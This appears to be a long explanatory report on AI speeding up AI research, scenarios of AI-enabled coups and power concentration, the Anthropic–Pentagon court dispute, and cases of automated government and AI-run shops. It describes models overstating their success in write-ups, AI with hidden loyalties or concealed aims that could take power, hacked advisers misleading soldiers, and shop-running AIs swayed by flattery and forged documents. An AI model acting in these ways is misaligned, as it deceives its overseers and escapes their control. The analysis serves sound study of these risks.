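| 1.3 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 42 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 32 months |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues smoothly until AI does nearly everything. If some parts of research stay hard to automate, uplift could level off long before it reaches 20.

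### How much does AI help its developers?

Uplift is hard to measure, partly because people are poor judges of their own. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports the results of a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

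Today's models are far better than those, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging how much AI helps them. The trial is also hard to repeat. When METR (2026) tried, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, since the people who benefited most stayed away. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding up programmers more than in early 2025, but could not say by how much.

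Companies' own figures are much higher. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as they had before AI wrote much of it, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree.

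A simplified example shows why a large increase in code is some evidence of higher productivity. Suppose a third of the value of a researcher's work comes from code and two-thirds from everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher 8^(1/3), or 2, times as productive. If code were useless without a matching amount of everything else, researchers would have had little reason to produce eight times as much unless the rest of their work had grown too. The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is as good as the rest, because AI can write long programs that do little, and extra code takes almost no effort to produce.

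According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 from Anthropic's Mythos model would mean that the company would do just as well with no AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and when thinking about what to do next. The author thought an uplift that large was very unlikely, but would have expected advanced AI much sooner if it were real.

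### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether a feedback loop has begun.

Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had therefore made about two years' progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80%.

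That figure allows a rough estimate of company-wide uplift. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. At the ends of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives factors of about 1.4 and 2.1.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported far larger gains, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. The answers also conflict less with the lower figures than they seem to, because in the earlier example of a compute bottleneck, with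 ρ at −0.2, twelve times as much thinking raises research output only threefold.

The acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including newer, unreleased models raised Anthropic's published estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

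Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the effect ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since then. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. In a separate March 2026 study, METR found that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test.

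AI progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result, because they arrived well before October 2025 and had already raised the earlier pace that METR compared the past year against. But METR thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably played a large part in late 2025.

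The main problem is that outsiders cannot check the analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a sensible reason for secrecy if the speed-up is real and dangerous, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and McCandlish acknowledged both motives.

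METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its staff criticised their host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

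METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress from accelerating over the next twelve months. If that is right, the compute bottleneck is not yet severe at Anthropic. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreements within the team. The compute bottleneck could still appear later, because the theoretical argument is about a company that has stopped adding chips, and Anthropic was adding them throughout the period.

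### Can AI do the research alone?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a more direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had never seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method.

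This is only one task, and most human researchers would also find it hard to devise a good new training method. Still, the result fits what METR learned at Anthropic, where AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. An assistant can double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments while people decide which ideas to test. For the feedback loop to run at full strength, AI would have to make those decisions well too. Otherwise, the human work would limit the overall pace, as the remaining human tasks do in the economic growth models.

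Forecasters interpret this evidence very differently. Five days after METR's study appeared, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. All the authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Before the update, even the author with the shortest forecast had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors now put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

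An acceleration at one company is evidence that AI can speed up research, but it does not show how soon AI will be able to choose the right questions. The revision therefore depends heavily on recent trends continuing. The speed with which Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research is some reason to think they will. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the last few per cent may be much harder than the first quarter, because companies first give AI the work it does best.

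Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's forecast. But a 20% chance within about two years is still worrying, and it puts Erdil much closer to the AI Futures Project on near-term risk than the dates suggest.

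## From 2025: how a small group could take or keep power

If AI better than any human expert arrives within a few years, a handful of executives and officials may be the first to control it. Until now, anyone trying to seize or keep power has needed a great deal of help from other people. Whether this group could use AI to take over a country depends on how much of that help they would still need.

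### Soldiers, officials and workers

In a coup, a small group seizes the government, usually with force or the threat of it. The plotters need soldiers to occupy key buildings, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going. In March 1920 a German coup failed because the plotters had only the soldiers. A brigade of several thousand men marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor. The regular army refused to fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But a general strike stopped the city's trains and cut off its electricity, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

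Refusal to cooperate doesn't always stop a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, if they could keep the rest of the army from stepping in. Plotters therefore need active help from some people and passive acceptance from many more. In established democracies they rarely get either, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

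A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. Suppose everyone who knows about it has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of ten people then stays secret 90% of the time, a plot of 100 people 37% of the time, and a plot of 1,000 people about once in 23,000 attempts. These figures are only an illustration, because real plotters choose people they trust and tell most of their soldiers nothing until the day itself. But secrecy would be much easier if ten people with AI could do the work of 1,000.

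The same limit applies to any large project that most people would find abhorrent. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that labour gives ordinary people leverage because nobody can take it from them. A government that locks up an engineer still can't use her skill unless she cooperates.

### How AI could replace their cooperation

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, which is far beyond what existed when they wrote. They calculate that if such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, one company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a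 person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 billion to 50 billion workers. To use them for a plot, the company would have to take many of its chips away from paying customers, and somebody might notice.

Such a workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. This might happen without anyone planning a coup, because presidents and chief executives have real authority and it seems natural for an organisation's AI to follow their instructions. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers during an international crisis. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. In a human army, thousands of people would each have to decide whether to carry out an illegal order, and some would refuse. If the robots all run the same model, they will probably all respond the same way, and whoever designed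 the model will have made the decision years earlier.

AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its users while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at an AI company is most likely to arrange this. Writing in 2025, they noted that researchers had already built models with concealed aims as demonstrations, but judged that the deception was crude and that nobody could have put it into a major model without colleagues noticing. That protection weakens as AI takes over the colleagues' work. If each generation of AI builds the next, a hidden loyalty could also pass from a company's internal systems to those it later sells to governments. Detection methods will improve too, so the risk depends heavily on whether the people who check a model have AI and information as good as the developer's.

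The third danger is that a few people have the strongest AI to themselves. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. They may also withhold their most dangerous systems from the public, and even from most of their staff, for good safety reasons. A chief executive or a president could still demand access and then use the AI to create hidden loyalties that nobody else could find, so these dangers reinforce one another.

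Davidson and colleagues expected rising costs, faster progress and possible government control to reduce the number of leading developers. By late 2026 this had not happened, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close competitors. This is good evidence that no single company has become dominant so far, but we can infer little from it about how many people inside each company can use its best unreleased model.

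### Three routes to power

Once an army had enough autonomous weapons to do what a few battalions do now, plotters could stage a military coup without soldiers. They might control the weapons through the official chain of command, through software secretly designed to obey them, or by hacking. Hacking would be easier if most of the weapons ran the same software and therefore had the same flaws.

Armies want weapons that reliably do what a commander orders. But a weapon that could not take part in a coup would sometimes have to refuse an order, even when the commander insisted it was legal. Officers have good reason not to trust a machine with that judgement, since a mistaken refusal could lose a battle.

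AI could also help human soldiers carry out a coup. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has the army's support. Because few soldiers want to join the losing side, the false report could persuade enough of them to back the coup that it becomes true.

A company might instead build its own military force. In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, AI does all of a company's research and replaces its staff, and the company invests trillions of dollars in factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones, which attack the country's leaders. No employee can warn anyone because AI has replaced them all. The company could not hide factories on that scale, but it would not need to if ordinary robots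 could switch from making consumer goods to making weapons. The warning sign would be the company's industrial capacity, which regulators could see long before there was an army. This route also requires the most technological progress, since it needs an industrial explosion as well as very capable AI.

An elected leader could remove the checks on his power one by one. This route needs no robots and less advanced AI than the others. A leader who replaced officials with AI loyal to him would no longer face delays, leaks or resignations. Governments also have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. A leader could use cheap AI to search every opponent's taxes, permits and business records for small offences while leaving supporters alone. Each step might be legal or nearly so, so there may never be a day like 13 March 1920, when everyone could see that it was time to strike.

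Elections might continue even if a small group held power. Hadshar describes a future America in which political parties use AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whichever candidate offers the best benefits. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and most people are content because they are getting richer.

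### Hadshar's scenario for 2029 to 2035

Hadshar tells a fuller story of this kind in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The companies in it, Apex AI and Paradox AI, are fictional. Some of its events depend on an intelligence explosion, but others could happen without one:

| Date | What happens | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex's AI matches human scientists at AI research and then improves very fast. Rivals follow within months, including some in China | Yes, this is the explosion |
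| After 2029 | Out of fear of China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers | No, fear of China and a modest lead for Apex would be enough |
| By 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers | Not in principle, but three years would be very fast without one |
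| By 2032 | The president tries to stop Apex from merging with Paradox, but gives up when the council's economic models predict disaster | No, governments already give way to industries they depend on |
| By 2032 | The council's AI quietly favours Apex, and weaker models cannot detect it | Probably, because Apex needs a large technical lead |
| By 2035 | The American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated | Almost certainly |
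| By 2035 | Systems run by Apex and Paradox draft the council's proposals, assess the options and filter the news | No, if everyone relies on the same few suppliers |

By 2035 in the story, the executives' systems already influence every major decision. The executives could openly take over the council, but they therefore don't need to, and nobody stages a coup.

To triple in six years, the American economy would have to grow by 20% a year, which no large economy has come close to sustaining. The stagnation of other countries is harder to explain, because Chinese developers begin their own intelligence explosion within months of Apex's and the story gives no reason for them to fall so far behind.

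Without the steps that need an explosion, the AI industry would still have great influence over a government that depends on it for money and advice. That would be bad for democracy, but rival companies could expose biased advice and a later government could break up the council. Hadshar partly agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, the likely result would be a moderate concentration of power like others in history. But Hadshar expects the best AI to be far ahead of everyone else's even without a big explosion, because developers would differ in ability and take time to release their models.

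Hadshar's article also lists developments that would spread power. The explosion might not happen or might fizzle out, which would let slower companies catch up. Strong competition could give most people equally good AI, and AI could help citizens express their preferences and see what their governments are doing.

### Would it work?

All three routes assume very capable AI, though an elected leader would need less capable AI than the others. They may not require the AI to be obedient. Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger exists whether or not developers solve the alignment problem. If developers solve it, they can align AI with one person as easily as with the public. If they fail and the AI hides its real aims, a leader might still trust it enough to stage a coup, and the AI could then take power itself. Failing to align the AI prevents a coup only when it is so visibly unreliable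 that nobody would depend on it.

However, would-be dictators could not rehearse a coup, so they would be trusting their lives to how an AI behaves in a situation it had never encountered. A human conspirator who backs out can ruin a plot, and so could an AI whose training to obey the law turned out to be stronger than its training to obey the leader. Leaders who understood this might hesitate. But leaders often overestimate their followers' loyalty, and even a failed coup could do great harm.

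Rival companies are best placed to notice a hidden loyalty or a sudden gain in ability in a competitor's AI, since they understand the technology and would lose most if that competitor took power. They could offer the government their own AI to check the competitor's systems. This works if their AI is nearly as good, as it was in late 2026, but not if one company is years ahead or the government has merged them all into a single project.

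Other countries would have strong reasons to resist a group that planned to rule the world, and some have nuclear weapons. Hadshar's article also points out that no existing institution takes all the important decisions, so a group that captured even the strongest government would still be far from controlling the world. Other countries would find it much harder to reverse a takeover inside a single country. Foreign governments rarely intervene to restore democracy in a major power, especially a nuclear-armed one.

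Some people, including Christiano, worry more that AI will take power for itself. Both kinds of takeover need similar abilities, but a human plotter starts with advantages that an AI lacks. A president can legally order weapons, and a chief executive can decide who monitors the company's models. An AI acting for itself would have to acquire such authority secretly or trick people into granting it.

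A coup therefore looks easier once somebody has decided to attempt one, but most leaders may never want to. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A misaligned AI, by contrast, could appear by accident in a company where everybody meant well. So a coup is not necessarily more likely than an AI takeover, even if it would be easier to carry out.

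### Obedient AI and weak states

Much of the work on AI safety aims to make AI do what its operators want. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, the philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) argues that success would be dangerous because it would give those operators enormous power. Friederich thinks somebody would almost certainly misuse that power catastrophically in the end. Even if the first operators were decent, their successors might not be. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post with the same title as Hadshar's article, likewise warns that reliably obedient AI could produce states that no longer answer to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier tyranny.

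The argument depends on how many people control the AI. If a hundred million people each had equally good obedient AI, they could use it to resist one another, and nobody would necessarily gain control. Friederich's worry applies when a few people command most of the AI systems, which is likely if AI stays as expensive to build and run as it is now.

Friederich would prefer AI that develops over generations as a shared social project and lives alongside people without simply carrying out anyone's orders. Such AI could refuse to help a tyrant. But if it were wrong about what was good for people, they might be unable to correct it, because it could refuse a good operator too. Anyone choosing between this design and AI that follows orders has to judge whether bad operators or bad AI is the greater danger.

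In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier describe an opposite danger, in which the state becomes too weak. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of the "narrow corridor", in which people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could push a country out of this corridor by helping the government watch and control everyone, or by making companies, criminals and other private groups too capable for the government to govern.

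As an example of the second danger, suppose a tax office keeps its present staff and software while every large company acquires thousands of AI accountants and lawyers. The companies can rearrange their affairs faster than the office can examine them and appeal every decision. The government loses revenue, its services get worse, and people turn to private companies for security and justice. The elected government no longer decides very much, even though nobody has staged a coup.

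Spreading powerful AI widely makes a coup harder but gives more people the means to defy the law. Reserving it for the state has the opposite effects. The officials who ignored Kapp saved an elected government, but officials can also refuse a legitimate government's orders and block reforms that people voted for.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 raised the question of whether a company may restrict how a government uses its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's contract terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

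In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a threat to the security of government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits.

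Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

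The government used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with the company afterwards. By then the government had accepted that Anthropic could not secretly access its models once the military was using them, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

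On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority held that training models not to do certain things, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating them. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the Associated Press reported in Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

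Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The law in the California case applies only if an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges did, however, disagree about the government's motive. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas observes that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public campaigning for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also barred contractors from unrelated business with the company. Lin's account of that decision is more convincing.

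The evidence that Claude might fail in battle was thin. The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, but Anthropic had later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The example that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly in California involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model. The majority was right that a developer can influence how its model behaves through training and updates, but that is true of every AI developer, so the reasoning could apply to any company that builds limits into a model it sells to the military.

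The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She wrote that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries when it passed the law. Before the appeals ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had defended the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system.

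Each side was guarding against one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. The Pentagon did not want a private company to have a say in how its weapons behave, and a company with that influence could abuse it. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance, which can replace informers, and autonomous weapons, which can replace soldiers, because these two uses would do most to reduce a government's dependence on people. "All lawful uses" would be a sufficient limit if the law were up to date and somebody independent enforced it. Neither court had to decide what the limits should be. Congress could set limits that bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers, and these would have more democratic authority than a company's terms of service.

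The case also shows why one company's refusal is a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In 1920 Kapp could not find another central bank or other railway workers, but a government that can buy similar AI from several companies needs only one of them to agree.

Courts also act slowly compared with a coup. Lin ruled six months after the ban, and the appeals court ruled nearly seven months after Hegseth's formal decision. Judges can move faster in an emergency. When Anthropic asked the appeals court in March to suspend the designation, the court answered in four weeks, but it refused because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

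In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

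## From 2025: AI as manager, official and military adviser

Governments let software make decisions about people long before they could buy models like the one Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over. Two of the worst failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, involved fairly simple systems that many people had the authority to stop.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who might have under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department asked for proof that the report was right, and demanded money back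 if the person could not supply it.

Average income is badly misleading for people who work irregularly, as many welfare recipients do. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000.

The scheme's planners hoped to collect more than A$1 billion, and by late 2016 the department was sending over 20,000 letters a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. Officials had occasionally averaged incomes before, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debts, which were sometimes based on earnings from five years earlier.

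Staff at a second department, Social Services, saw the problem before the scheme started. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November 2014 email in which one of them wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers gave the same advice. Social Services raised the issue with Human Services early in 2015, but the proposal that went to Cabinet that March mentioned neither averaging nor any need to change the law.

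Later checks failed too. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against averaging in individual cases, and in one ruling in March 2017 it called the practice unlawful. Neither department acted on these rulings, so a person who appealed could win, but everyone else's debts stood. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during work on the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption.

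The departments' own lawyers were little help by then. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that one legal team sought advice in September 2017 that would justify averaging. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke the law. The government later settled a class action that covered about 430,000 debts and more than A$720 million in repayments.

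Robodebt used arithmetic that anyone could do on paper, so cleverer software would not have fixed it. Several people knew the scheme was wrong but could not stop it, and those who could have relied on misleading accounts or did not follow up the warnings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some had made only small paperwork mistakes but had to repay everything they had received for the year. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the officials checking the files got no explanation of the scores. They could look for errors in a file but could not judge whether the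 model had picked it for a good reason.

In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers set it aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019 because its judges thought the law left no room for leniency. A parliamentary committee later blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament, which had demanded a tough approach to fraud. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

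Parliament had written the harsh rules, and officials were already applying them harshly before the model existed. The model was then used to help decide which families would face them.

### Shops run by AI

Experiments with AI managers in business have had much lower stakes. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model once promised to deliver orders in person, which it could not do, and that the shop lost money. The model did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to customers who asked for them.

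By December, newer models and stricter procedures had ended most of the losses. Anthropic had also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but this AI granted requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs were eager to please, a small example of why a second copy of a model is a weak check on the first. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded another version of the shopkeeper to give away its stock, including a games console, leaving it with losses of more than $1,000. One reporter used forged board documents to strip the AI chief executive of its authority.

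These models are out of date, so the losses are weak evidence of what an AI-run shop would earn today. The forged documents may be more instructive, because a human manager who received such papers could telephone a director to check them. In July 2026, experts told the broadcaster CNA that AI agents were still not ready to make all of a company's decisions. But an investor told CNA that start-ups were moving money from hiring to computing power for the same tasks.

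### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement (government purchases from private firms). Diella had started that year as an assistant on the state's website for citizens. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption.

The people who write an AI system's criteria, feed it data or maintain it could take bribes, even though the software cannot. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) pointed out that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation. In December a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether the official had helped to rig tenders. The allegations concerned the people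 best placed to influence Diella, not decisions made by Diella itself.

Diella also had less authority than its title suggested. The presidential decree that appointed Rama's government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with him. If Diella does come to choose suppliers, it will be useful to know whether losing bidders can see the reasons for its choices and whether officials ever reverse them.

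### Maven and the Minab school

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into a system, supplied by the software company Palantir, that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and assign targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that an American army corps using Maven had matched, with about 20 people, a targeting operation that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

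In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

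Claude's role in the strike is also unclear. Maven reportedly ran the model at the time, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He added that a human makes the final decision.

That may be true without explaining much. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Giving each target ten minutes of one person's attention would take seven people working around the clock, which any army could manage. Giving each two hours would take 83 people, and Maven's main attraction is that it needs fewer. But the rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because officers may have prepared many of them months before the war.

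Outdated intelligence can also lead to civilian deaths when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and databases. To establish whether AI made the difference at Minab, investigators would need to know whether Maven recommended the school as a target or moved it up the target list, and whether the officers who approved the strike could have seen that the information was old.

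### Companies without staff

After a disaster like Minab, investigators can at least look for a commander who is legally responsible. A company that AI runs from day to day might have nobody in that position, and lawmakers in Argentina have tried to decide in advance who would be legally responsible for such a company.

In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create what he called "non-human corporations". According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, any ordinary type of company would count as "automated" under article 14 if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its normal operation. The company would have to use its own assets to pay for damage its AI causes. Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) explains that the AI would have no legal personality, and the company would hold the rights and duties, as companies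 do now.

Milei's phrase went further than the bill. Corporate lawyers told CNA that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it, and that administrators who used AI to make decisions would still have to supervise the results. But computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires thought the bill's original version would even allow boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*.

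The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on rules written into a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Each would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations when it is founded (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*).

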